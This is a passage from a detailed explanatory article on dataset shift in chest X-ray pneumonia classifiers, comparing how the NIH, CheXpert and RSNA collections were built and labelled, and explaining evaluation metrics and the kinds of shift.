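# Dataset shift in chest X-ray pneumonia detection: the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections and the effect of class balancing

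## Pneumonia on a chest X-ray and how a classifier is scored

Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, which doctors most often document with a chest X-ray. A pneumonia classifier is a program that learns from thousands of labelled X-rays to distinguish images with signs of the disease from images without them. Researchers often train these classifiers on public collections. Three widely used ones are the NIH collection, from the US National Institutes of Health; CheXpert, from Stanford; and the RSNA collection, from the Radiological Society of North America. The RSNA collection was made by relabelling some of the NIH images, so the three collections come from only two hospitals.

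A classifier that does well on one collection can do worse on another because of dataset shift, which is any difference between training and later use in the joint distribution of images and labels, meaning how often each combination of image and label occurs. Measuring the drop in performance takes some care, because the label "pneumonia" and the usual scores are both more complicated than they look.

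### From an opacity to a diagnosis

Air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray, while bone, the heart and fluid look bright. When pneumonia fills the air sacs with fluid, that patch of lung looks whiter, and radiologists call it an opacity. *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines an opacity as any nonspecific area that absorbs more of the X-ray beam, and adds that the word does not indicate the cause. "Consolidation" is the narrower term for lung in which fluid or other material has replaced the air, and it does not indicate the cause either. Pneumonia, by contrast, is a diagnosis and normally means infection.

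Other conditions, including oedema (fluid that seeps into the lung, often from a failing heart) and bleeding, make the same white patch. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, the paper behind the RSNA collection, that pneumonia and oedema can look alike and that telling them apart takes clinical information and laboratory values. Their readers, who had neither, marked opacities that would suggest pneumonia in a patient with a cough and a fever, without knowing whether the patient had either symptom.

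The standard diagnosis of pneumonia combines clinical signs and symptoms with an image that confirms inflammation in the air sacs, according to *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia*, the American Thoracic Society's guideline (Jones, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025). Even so, they write that the diagnosis "carries substantial uncertainty". Symptoms are neither sensitive nor specific, and laboratory tests for the microbe miss many infections. In *D-PRISM*, a 2024 survey of intensive care clinicians, only 65% thought that both clinical and radiological findings were essential for diagnosis.

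X-rays also miss abnormalities that computed tomography (CT), a more accurate scan, can find. Jones and colleagues pooled eleven studies, with 939 patients, that compared the two for pneumonia. At the median, X-rays detected 70% of pneumonias, with a range of 16% to 94% across studies, and were correctly negative in 55% of patients without pneumonia. These patients needed a CT anyway, some because their X-ray was clear despite a strong suspicion of pneumonia, so the figures probably make X-rays look worse than they are in ordinary use. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a multicentre emergency-department study with a different balance of errors. X-rays in that study showed only 43.5% of the lung opacities found on CT, but were clear in 93.0% of patients who had none. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools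 for Chest Radiography* (2026), radiologists who already knew the CT result could see only 55.4% of 3,573 confirmed abnormalities, which included fractures and nodules as well as opacities, on the matching X-ray.

A classifier that receives only the X-ray can learn to find the opacities that radiologists tend to call pneumonia, but training cannot teach it to tell whether the patient has a fever or to detect an opacity that the X-ray did not record.

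### From an image to a call

The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and every image that scores above a chosen threshold counts as positive. The threshold and its resulting error rates make up the operating point. A lower threshold detects more pneumonia but also produces more false positives.

CheXNet (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), the best-known early pneumonia classifier, shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through a 121-layer neural network, which returns a probability of pneumonia. During training, a program compares each probability with the image's label and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, making repeated passes through the training set.

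A network of this size can memorise its examples, so researchers divide the images into three sets. The network learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and choose settings, usually including the threshold. They don't use the test set until the end, and only the test result is evidence of how the network performs on new images. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained on 98,637 NIH images from 28,744 patients, validated on 6,351 images from 1,672 patients, and tested on 420 images from 389 patients, with no patient in more than one set.

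X-rays of the same patient can easily end up in both the training and test sets. Two X-rays of one person share a skeleton, old scars and perhaps a pacemaker, so a network that memorised one can do well on the other. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (Singh, 2026) describes its 26,684 RSNA images as coming from 26,684 different patients. That cannot be right, because Shih and colleagues counted only 12,274 patients in the full set of 30,000 X-rays, including one who contributed 75. Their random identifiers identify examinations, not patients, so a split by identifier can put the same patient in both sets, which would inflate the test score by an unknown amount.

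An internal test uses unseen images from the hospital that supplied the training images. An external test uses images from another hospital and is harder and more informative. Testing an NIH-trained network on CheXpert is external, but testing it on RSNA is internal because the RSNA images come from the NIH collection. Unless someone removes the overlap, the RSNA test may include images the network was trained on.

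### The measures, on 1,000 patients

*External validation of risk scores and multivariate models* (2026) reports pneumonia in 29 of 718 outpatients, or 4.0%. At that rate, about 40 of 1,000 outpatients would have pneumonia. Suppose a classifier flags 32 of those 40 and 96 of the 960 without it.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 32 | 96 | 128 |
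| Score below the threshold | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 4%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray wants to know the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of flagged patients who are sick. Despite the good sensitivity and specificity, it is only 32 of 128, or 25%, mostly because the prevalence is low.

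Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 89.6% in this example (896 of 1,000). A program that always predicted "no pneumonia" would reach 96%. The same problem appears with Singh's detector. On 2,668 test images, it found 431 of 823 positives and raised 173 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.91. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for always predicting negative.

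Conversely, a classifier that always answers yes scores well on a test set where most images show disease. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, yes-or-no questions about X-ray findings. In one block of 452 questions, the finding was always present. A language model that received no image scored 91.8% on this block because it nearly always answered yes. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this because always giving the same answer scores exactly 50%. The same model's balanced accuracy was 49.4% across all the questions about whether a finding was present. The classifier in the table has a balanced accuracy of 85%.

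Each of these measures is calculated at a single threshold, while AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, takes all thresholds into account. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. AUC is also the chance that a random positive image scores above a random negative one. The table's patients form 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the sick patient has the higher score in 34,560 of them. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In a separate experiment on the NIH labels, CheXNet's AUC was 0.768 for pneumonia, the second lowest of the 14 findings that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested, and 0.937 for emphysema.

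AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged, but a fixed threshold then produces quite different calls, and a given score no longer means the same thing. The change does affect calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 patients a score of 0.20, about ten of them should have pneumonia.

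Many classifiers give probabilities that don't match observed frequencies, sometimes by design. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet, they gave errors on positive images more weight in proportion to how rare those images were. Under that weighting, the ideal score for an image of average risk is 0.5, however uncommon pneumonia is in the training set. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, where 0 is perfect. The gap was 0.139 for a system that used only the image and between 0.254 and 0.505 for the language models.

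### How uncertain the human reference is

All these measures are calculated as if the label were correct. For pneumonia, the label is usually one or more people's reading of the X-ray, and CheXNet's comparison with radiologists shows how much that matters.

The comparison used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. From the table, F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, which gives 64 / (64 + 96 + 8), or 0.38. True negatives do not affect it. Swapping the reference and the prediction does not change it either, so for two human readers F1 measures how much their pneumonia calls overlap. If each reader calls 50 images pneumonia and 20 of those images are the same, their F1 is 0.40.

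Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, independently labelled the 420 test images. They had no patient information, and there were no CT scans or medical records to confirm the labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore computed CheXNet's F1 score against each radiologist, and each radiologist's against the other three and CheXNet, then averaged the four results for each. CheXNet scored 0.435 (95% confidence interval 0.387 to 0.481), and the radiologists averaged 0.387 (0.330 to 0.442). The interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero. The four radiologists scored 0.383, 0.356, 0.365 and 0.442, so one of them scored higher than the model.

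Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that CheXNet detects pneumonia at a level exceeding practising radiologists. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the model agreed with the four radiologists in the test slightly better than they agreed with one another. The radiologists' mean F1 among themselves was about 0.37, calculated from the published averages. With agreement that low, a high score against any one of them would be suspicious. The test also left out information used in clinical practice, since neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a lateral view of the chest, which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need. The test images came from the same NIH collection as the training set, so the experiment did not measure how the model performs on images from other collections.

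Readers still disagreed in later work with many more of them. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, collected spoken readings of CheXpert images from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. On the 22,712 images with several independent readings, they measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with a visible edge), 0.61 for consolidation and 0.30 for pneumonia. Readers also hedged more often about pneumonia than about any other finding, in 78.1% of the readings. Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous labels rather than rare findings. The method probably adds to it, since two people who see the same patch count as disagreeing if one names the opacity ("consolidation") and the other names the diagnosis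 ("pneumonia").

Agreement looks better when the question is narrower. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists answered yes or no about one named finding on each of 200 images, half of which had the finding. They were right on 86.0% and 82.0% of the images, and gave the same answer on 81.0% (a kappa of 0.62). The eight systems tested were open-weight models, not the strongest commercial ones, and scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The questions covered eight findings, so these figures are not specific to pneumonia.

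Singh's detector has an F1 of 0.60 and CheXNet has 0.435, but Singh rightly warns against comparing them. The two sets of X-rays come from the same hospital but are labeled differently. Singh's labels record whether a radiologist drew a box around a suspicious opacity, while CheXNet's record whether each of four radiologists thought the image showed pneumonia. The share of positives also affects F1. It was 31% in Singh's test set, where a program that called every image positive would have had an F1 of 0.47.

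## What the NIH, CheXpert and RSNA collections contain

The three collections differ in how their images were labeled for pneumonia. At the NIH, software searched radiologists' written reports for names of diseases. The software for CheXpert, Stanford's collection, also searched reports but gave uncertain mentions a separate label. For the RSNA collection, radiologists reread a selection of the NIH images without using the reports. The NIH and Stanford collections also differ in their patients, the X-ray views taken and how researchers converted the X-rays into image files.

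### The NIH collection

The NIH images come from the NIH Clinical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, a hospital used only for clinical research, whose patients volunteer for trials. NIH (2017) noted when it announced the release that many of the patients had advanced lung disease. The NIH Clinical Center's *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories*, the description that accompanies the files, says the collection contains about 60% of the hospital's frontal chest X-rays and is more representative of real patients than earlier collections. It may represent this hospital well, but people who enrol in trials are not typical of people who see a doctor about a cough.

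*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) described the first version of the NIH collection, with 108,948 images of 32,717 patients, taken between 1992 and 2015 and labelled for eight findings. The team then expanded it to 14 findings. This version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients and is what researchers normally mean by "the NIH dataset". The update also changed the old labels. The number of images labelled "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy patch in the lung, nearly doubled from 10,317 to 19,871, although the collection grew by only 3%.

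All the images are meant to be frontal, but a frontal view can be posteroanterior (PA) or anteroposterior (AP). In a PA view, the beam enters through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view, it enters through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand, and the heart looks bigger because it is farther from the detector. Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, counted 67,310 PA and 44,810 AP images.

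The mean patient age was 46.9 years, with a standard deviation of 16.6. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a few errors in the age data, including 16 implausible ages. It also found only five pneumonia-positive images of men aged 80 or over, too few to analyse pneumonia by age and sex.

The collection includes minors, so descriptions of it as adults-only are wrong. Shih and colleagues counted 1,639 minors and 28,255 adults among the NIH images they relabelled. They call these patients, but the counts add up to 29,894, the number of X-rays they kept, and there were only 12,274 patients. About 5.5% of the X-rays therefore show minors, and the number of individual children is unknown.

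Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which hold the image along with settings for displaying it. Wang and colleagues extracted each image, set its brightness range from the file's default display settings, and shrank it from roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Baltruschat and colleagues point out that the resizing did not preserve the image's proportions, so a chest can look stretched or squashed. The released files are PNGs with 8 bits per pixel, which allows 256 levels of grey.

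### How software produced the NIH labels

Wang and colleagues took the labels from the reports radiologists had written during normal care. Two programs, DNorm and MetaMap, searched the "findings" and "impression" sections for disease names and matched them to standard medical concepts. Wang and colleagues wrote rules that used the grammar of each sentence to discard diseases the radiologist had ruled out. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for example, the rules link "clear of" to all three diseases and drop them.

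The rules also discarded diseases that the radiologist only suspected and described with phrases such as "concern for pneumonia" or "cannot exclude". An image whose report mentioned pneumonia only as a suspicion therefore received the same negative pneumonia label as an image of clear lungs.

Two annotators checked the labels by reading 900 randomly selected reports. For pneumonia, the software had a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 87.3%. On a separate set of reports from Indiana, precision was 44.4% and recall was 80.0%, so more than half of its pneumonia labels there were wrong. The NIH Clinical Center estimates that the labels overall are more than 90% accurate.

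These checks compare the labels with the reports and do not show whether the reports match the images. They can also hide odd cases. The report that Wang and colleagues print as an example of pneumonia describes unchanged infiltrates and consolidation but does not contain the word "pneumonia".

Pneumonia is rare in the resulting labels. Wang and colleagues list 1,353 positive images, and 1,046 of these also have at least one other finding. Baltruschat and colleagues counted 1,431 positive images in the released files, or 1.28% of all images. More than half of the collection, 60,412 images, has no finding.

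### The CheXpert collection

CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) contains 224,316 images of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients, taken at Stanford Hospital in California between October 2002 and July 2017. Many papers give slightly smaller numbers because they count only the training set, which has 223,414 images of 64,540 patients. The validation set covers another 200 patients and the test set 500.

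AP images make up 85% of the frontal images in Stanford's CheXpert collection, compared with 40% in the NIH collection. *Multi-Task Driven Explainable Diagnosis of COVID-19 using Chest X-ray Images* (2020) reports 161,590 AP images and 29,420 PA images in the CheXpert training set; the rest are lateral or single-lung views. To compare the two collections on equal terms, researchers usually have to discard CheXpert's lateral views, since the NIH collection excludes them by design.

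The NIH and CheXpert images also went through different processing. In *CheXpert Plus*, an expanded release of the collection, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) printed the code that converts the hospital's DICOM files into CheXpert's JPGs. The code scales the pixel values to a range of 0 to 255, inverts images stored with black and white reversed, and then applies histogram equalisation, which increases contrast by spreading the pixel values more evenly across the range of greys. Wang and colleagues describe no such step for the NIH images. X-rays of the same patient taken on the same machine would therefore look different after each hospital's processing.

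According to *SHAMSUL* (2023), CheXpert comes in a large version of 440 GB and a small version of 11 GB, whose images are about 390 by 320 pixels. Neither version has the full range of greys in the hospital's original files. *CheXpert Plus* added each patient's age, sex, race and insurance type, among other details, but it plots the distribution of ages without giving an average to compare with the NIH's.

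### How CheXpert labels a report

Irvin and colleagues wrote a labelling program that works in three steps:

1. It searches the impression section, where the radiologist summarises the main findings, for phrases on a list that radiologists had compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It first looks for certain expressions of doubt, then for negations, then for other expressions of doubt. The order matters because "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains the word "exclude", and a program that checked for negations first would read the phrase as a denial. A mention that matches none of the rules counts as positive.
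3. It combines the mentions into one label for each finding. One positive mention makes the label positive. If there are no positive mentions, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If there are only negative mentions, the label is negative, and if the radiologist did not mention the finding at all, the label stays blank.

In one sample report, a radiologist wrote that a pattern in the lungs could come from "an atypical infection or chronic fibrotic change", and the CheXpert labeling program marked pneumonia as uncertain. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, but Irvin and colleagues included it as a label for images that suggested infection as the main explanation.

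Irvin and colleagues also tested the NIH's labelling method on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. For pneumonia, the NIH method had an F1 score of 0.66 for detecting any mention and 0.25 for detecting an uncertain one, while CheXpert's program scored 0.99 and 0.82. The comparison favours CheXpert's program, because they had developed it on other reports from the same hospital. The NIH method's low score for uncertain mentions still matters, because the method has to recognise an uncertain mention before it can discard it.

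The program labels the whole examination, which can include several images. A frontal image can therefore have a positive label because of something the radiologist saw only on the lateral view.

The gap between reports and images weakens these labels more than software errors do. Chambon and colleagues found that CheXpert's labelling program had an average F1 across all 14 findings of 0.92 against radiologists who had read the reports, but only 0.35 against radiologists who had looked at the images. The test sets were small, with 339 and 154 examples. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) found a similar gap when radiologists labelled the CheXpert test set once from the images and once from the reports. The average kappa between the two sets of labels was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*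 (2025), two radiologists checked a sample of the labels, and pneumonia was among the findings with the lowest agreement.

For this reason, Irvin and colleagues scored models against the majority vote of radiologists who read the images, three for the validation set and five for the test set, rather than against the program's labels. A network trained on CheXpert therefore learns from labels based on reports but is scored on the official test set against labels based on images.

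### What to do with an uncertain pneumonia

The uncertain label is a minor complication for most findings but the main issue for pneumonia, because uncertain cases outnumber positive ones by more than three to one. Irvin and colleagues counted 4,576 positive examinations and 15,658 uncertain ones. Chambon and colleagues counted 6,042 positive images, 18,771 uncertain, 2,806 negative and 195,843 blank.

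Researchers usually treat a blank label as a negative, and blanks make up almost 99% of the resulting pneumonia negatives. Radiologists rarely write "no pneumonia". They are much more likely to describe what they see than to name the disease. "Lung opacity" is marked positive in 105,567 images, 17 times as many as pneumonia. If a radiologist reports an opacity in the lower right lung and leaves the diagnosis to the patient's doctor, the image counts as negative for pneumonia.

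Researchers can handle the uncertain images in several ways, and the choice determines what the pneumonia class contains. The table below applies four of these methods to Chambon and colleagues' counts. Irvin and colleagues named the first three U-Zeros, U-Ignore and U-Ones.

| Treatment of uncertain images | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as negative (U-Zeros) | 6,042 | 217,420 | 2.7% |
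| Leave out (U-Ignore) | 6,042 | 198,649 | 3.0% |
| Count as positive (U-Ones) | 24,813 | 198,649 | 11.1% |
| Leave out, along with all blanks | 6,042 | 2,806 | 68.3% |

Counting CheXpert's uncertain pneumonia images as positive quadruples the class, but the radiologist was unsure about three out of four of the resulting positives, so the network learns something closer to whether a radiologist would mention pneumonia as a possibility. Counting them as negative keeps doubtful cases out of the positive class but puts 18,771 suspected pneumonias among the negatives, some of which must be real. Leaving them out avoids both problems but removes many of the difficult images, and if researchers also leave them out of the test set, the test becomes easier than real practice. Keeping only images explicitly labeled positive or negative produces a small dataset in which most images show pneumonia,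 because radiologists usually rule out the disease in writing only for unusual patients.

Irvin and colleagues tried two more approaches. In one, they trained a network without the uncertain images, used it to assign each of those images a probability, and then continued training with the probabilities as labels. In the other, they made "uncertain" a third class that the network learned to predict alongside positive and negative.

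Irvin and colleagues compared all five approaches to uncertain labels on the 200 validation examinations, but only for five findings, not including pneumonia. For atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting them as negative, a statistically significant difference. They suggest that radiologists usually write "possible atelectasis" when they consider it the most likely finding.

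For consolidation, the closest of the five findings to pneumonia, counting uncertain labels as positive instead gave the lowest AUC, 0.899, while the other four approaches scored between 0.932 and 0.939. The difference was not significant. Irvin and colleagues suggest that it arose because radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation" and the readers of the images tended to settle on atelectasis. That explanation may not apply to pneumonia. The study does not show which approach is best for pneumonia, so a CheXpert pneumonia score is hard to interpret if the paper does not explain how it handled uncertain labels.

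### How radiologists relabelled the RSNA images

Shih and colleagues built the RSNA collection for a machine-learning competition in 2018. They started with the NIH images and their text-mined labels, and chose 30,000 X-rays in three groups:

- 15,000 with a pneumonia-like label, meaning "pneumonia", "infiltration" or "consolidation"
- 7,500 chosen at random from those labelled "no findings"
- 7,500 chosen at random from the rest, which had other findings but no pneumonia-like label

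Half of the RSNA images have a pneumonia-like label, compared with at most 23% of the full NIH collection, an upper bound reached only if no image has more than one of the three labels. AP views are also more common in the RSNA selection, at 46% compared with 40%. The selection is therefore far from a random sample of the NIH collection, although some later papers describe it as one. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) correctly describes the RSNA images as enriched with pneumonia-related diagnoses.

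Shih and colleagues converted the PNG files to DICOM and added the patient's age and sex and the view. The images had already been reduced to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 256 greys, and the conversion did not restore the lost detail. Unlike most DICOM files, those in the RSNA collection are therefore not hospital originals. Shih and colleagues also published a list linking their random identifiers to the NIH ones, so researchers can find patients who appear in both collections.

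Eighteen radiologists from 16 academic institutions read the images. Six represented the RSNA, and the other 12 were chest specialists from the Society of Thoracic Radiology. They worked on their own computers rather than hospital diagnostic workstations, but they could adjust brightness, contrast and magnification. All of them first practised independently on the same 50 images, then compared results.

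For each image, a reader either drew boxes around suspicious opacities or, if there were none, chose one of two labels. "Normal" covered healthy lungs, including those of a patient with healed rib fractures. "No Opacity/Not Normal" covered everything else, such as a large heart, and could include an opacity that did not look like pneumonia. Readers also rated each box as high, medium or low probability. They were instructed to leave out obvious masses, nodules, collapsed lobes and thin bands of atelectasis. A reader who could not decide could mark the case as a question, and a chest radiologist resolved it.

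Each of the six RSNA readers labelled 5,000 of the 30,000 images, with no overlap. Two chest specialists also read 4,527 of these, giving them three independent readings. A specialist reread another 707 images, and Shih and colleagues used only the specialist's answer for those. About 85% of the collection therefore has a label that depends on one person.

For images with three readings, the majority vote determined the category. Boxes needed a further step, because readers could agree that an image showed pneumonia but disagree about where. If one radiologist marked an area that neither of the other two did, Shih and colleagues called the box isolated and sent the image to one of two senior chest specialists, who could see all three readings. If the specialist agreed with the box, it stayed and the image counted as positive, even though the other two readers had seen nothing there. Otherwise,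 the box was removed. In total, 1,380 of the 4,527 images (30%) needed adjudication, either because of an isolated box or because there was no majority.

The final version keeps only the boxes rated medium or high. An image whose only box was rated low was labelled "No Opacity/Not Normal", which is a negative label. Shih and colleagues excluded 106 images because they showed the abdomen, were lateral views or cut off too much of the chest, so the NIH collection, though described as frontal, contains some images that are not frontal chest X-rays.

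The competition's test set contained 3,000 of the images with three readings, and the other 1,527 went into the training set. The test labels are therefore more reliable than most of the training labels. Where two boxes overlapped by at least half, Shih and colleagues kept only the overlap, so the average box is smaller in the test set (51,063 pixels) than in the training set (77,663 pixels). This difference matters more for programs that locate pneumonia than for classifiers that give a yes or no for the whole image.

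### The same image with two different labels

The RSNA images come from the NIH collection, so each has two labels for pneumonia, and these often disagree. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2021) matched the two sets of labels on 26,684 images while developing a method for finding mislabelled ones.

| NIH label | Images | RSNA positive | RSNA negative | Share RSNA positive |
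|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 808 | 367 | 441 | 45% |
| Consolidation or infiltration, but not pneumonia | 12,539 | 3,988 | 8,551 | 32% |
| Other findings only | 6,668 | 1,101 | 5,567 | 17% |
| No finding | 6,669 | 556 | 6,113 | 8% |
| Total | 26,684 | 6,012 | 20,672 | 23% |

More than half of the images that the NIH labels as pneumonia are negative in the RSNA collection. Only 6% of the RSNA positives have the NIH's pneumonia label. The other 5,645 do not, including 556 with no NIH finding at all. The two labels conflict on 6,086 images, or 23% of the total.

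An image with the NIH's pneumonia label is more than five times as likely to be an RSNA positive as one with no finding, but kappa for this table is only 0.06. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) compared several sets of expert labels for the NIH images, including the RSNA's, and also found "none to slight" agreement on pneumonia.

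An NIH definition of pneumonia broadened to include consolidation and infiltration covers 72% of the RSNA positives, but two-thirds of the images it counts as positive are RSNA negatives.

Some of the conflicts are errors by the text-mining software, and some are mistakes by a single RSNA reader. Many are probably neither, because the radiologist who wrote the original report may have known the patient's symptoms and seen earlier X-rays, while the RSNA reader had only the one image.

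Bernhardt and colleagues treated the RSNA labels as correct because they needed a reference for their experiment. They could not tell whether "consolidation" and "infiltration" should count as pneumonia, so for those images they took the RSNA labels and deliberately flipped about 10% of them. The benchmark's 12.6% error rate is therefore not the error rate of the NIH labels.

The "no finding" row also gives a rough idea of how many possible pneumonias the NIH labels miss. Shih and colleagues chose those images at random, so about 8% of all 60,412 "no finding" images in the NIH collection, or about 5,000, would probably be positive by the RSNA's standard. That is more than three times the number of images labeled as pneumonia in the whole NIH collection.

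In the RSNA collection, 22.5% of images are positive. That share depends on how Shih and colleagues chose the images, so it does not represent the patients of any hospital. It can also change with how researchers divide the data. A random tenth of the 26,684 images would have about 600 positives, but Singh's test set has 823, so its images must have been sampled or counted some other way.

### The three collections side by side

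| | NIH ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | RSNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Stanford Hospital, California | NIH Clinical Center |
| Years of the X-rays | 1992–2015 | 2002–2017 | Within 1992–2015 |
| Images | 112,120 | 224,316 | 30,000, including 106 excluded from labelling |
| Patients | 30,805 | 65,240 | 12,274, all from the NIH collection |
| Views | 60% PA, 40% AP | 13% PA, 72% AP, 15% lateral or other (training set) | 54% PA, 46% AP |
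| Age | Mean 46.9 years; includes minors | Ages in *CheXpert Plus*, without an average | 5.5% of X-rays show minors |
| Files | PNG, resized to a square, 256 greys | JPG with increased contrast, in two sizes | NIH PNGs converted to DICOM |
| Origin of the labels | Software that searched reports | Software that searched report summaries | Radiologists who read the images, mostly one per image |
| Doubtful cases | Negative | Separate "uncertain" label | Negative if the only box has a low rating |
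| Pneumonia positives | 1,431 images (1.3%) | 6,042 images (2.7%), plus 18,771 uncertain (8.4%) | 6,012 of 26,684 images (22.5%) |

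## Four kinds of dataset shift and how to tell them apart

A classifier trained on one collection can fail on another for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. If pneumonia is more common at the new hospital, researchers can adjust the classifier's probabilities. If the scanner is different, they can process the images to look more alike. Neither step helps if the two hospitals use the label "pneumonia" for different things. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that the wrong correction can make a classifier worse, so researchers need to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it.

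### One distribution, two factorisations

Dataset shift is a change in the joint distribution of images and labels, written P(x, y) for image x and label y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, split this distribution into two factors in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

- P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y), which is how common each label is, times what images with that label look like
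- P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), which is how common each image is, times how likely that image is to have the label

In the earlier example of 1,000 outpatients, suppose the only thing recorded about an image is whether it scores above the threshold. The share of patients who have pneumonia and a high score is 3.2%, which can be calculated in two ways. It is the prevalence times the sensitivity (0.04 × 0.80), and also the share of high scores times the positive predictive value (0.128 × 0.25).

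If prevalence rises to 20% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value rises from 25% to 67%. A change in P(y) alone therefore changes P(y | x). Roschewitz and colleagues incorrectly write that prevalence shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same mistake in their closing summary, although their formal definition correctly keeps P(x | y) fixed.

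The more useful factorisation depends on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as a problem in which the disease causes the symptoms. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) propose that the image causes the label if editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. By that test, the image causes the RSNA labels, because the readers had no other information. The NIH and CheXpert labels are harder to classify because they come from reports, and Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist writing a report may also use blood tests or other results.

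Castro and colleagues also add a third variable, z, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The X-ray is an imperfect measurement of z. Including z makes it possible to distinguish a change in the patients from a change in the equipment.

### The four definitions

- Acquisition shift is a difference in P(x | z). The same chest would produce a different image, because of the scanner, the view, the markers or the file processing.
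- Prevalence shift is a difference in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Positive images become more or less common, but the images within each class look as they did before.
- Label-definition shift is a difference in P(y | x) that comes from the labelling itself. The same image would get a different label. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it concept shift.
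- Selection shift is a difference in P(s = 1 | x, y), where s is 1 if an example entered the collection and 0 if it did not.

The effect of selection follows from Bayes' rule:

P(x, y | s = 1) = P(x, y) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)

The collection has the distribution of the population it came from, with each kind of example weighted by its chance of inclusion. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore treat selection as a cause of shift rather than a kind of shift. Random selection leaves the distribution unchanged. Selection by label alone produces prevalence shift. Selection by image alone produces covariate shift, which changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Selection that depends on both can change any part of the distribution.

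Selection by label can be extreme. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares three sets of breast images, in which 27 of 103 cases, 36 of 78 and 447 of 449 were malignant. No ordinary clinic would have a malignancy rate of 99.6%, so whoever assembled the third set probably chose cases by diagnosis.

Selection shift, as used here, also covers differences in who comes to a hospital, such as when one hospital's patients are older or sicker. Castro and colleagues call this population shift and define it as a difference in P(z).

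### Hard cases

Acquisition shift occurs when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner and images of the same patients look different. The labels can also change. If the new images show faint opacities that the old ones missed, radiologists will report pneumonia more often, even though no more patients are ill and the radiologists' standards are the same.

An epidemic that doubles the number of pneumonia patients causes a prevalence shift if the new cases look like the old ones. If a new virus causes a different pattern of opacities, P(x | y) changes too, a change that Castro and colleagues call manifestation shift. The type of shift also depends on what the label y records. During an epidemic, a faint opacity is more likely to be pneumonia, so P(y | x) rises if y is the disease. If y is the opinion of a reader who sees only the image and follows a fixed rule, as in the RSNA collection,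 P(y | x) stays the same and the epidemic causes a covariate shift.

If a stricter radiologist rereads the same X-rays, only the labels change. This is label-definition shift, but it is easy to mistake for prevalence shift because the share of positives also falls. Comparing the NIH and RSNA labels for the same images shows how large the effect can be.

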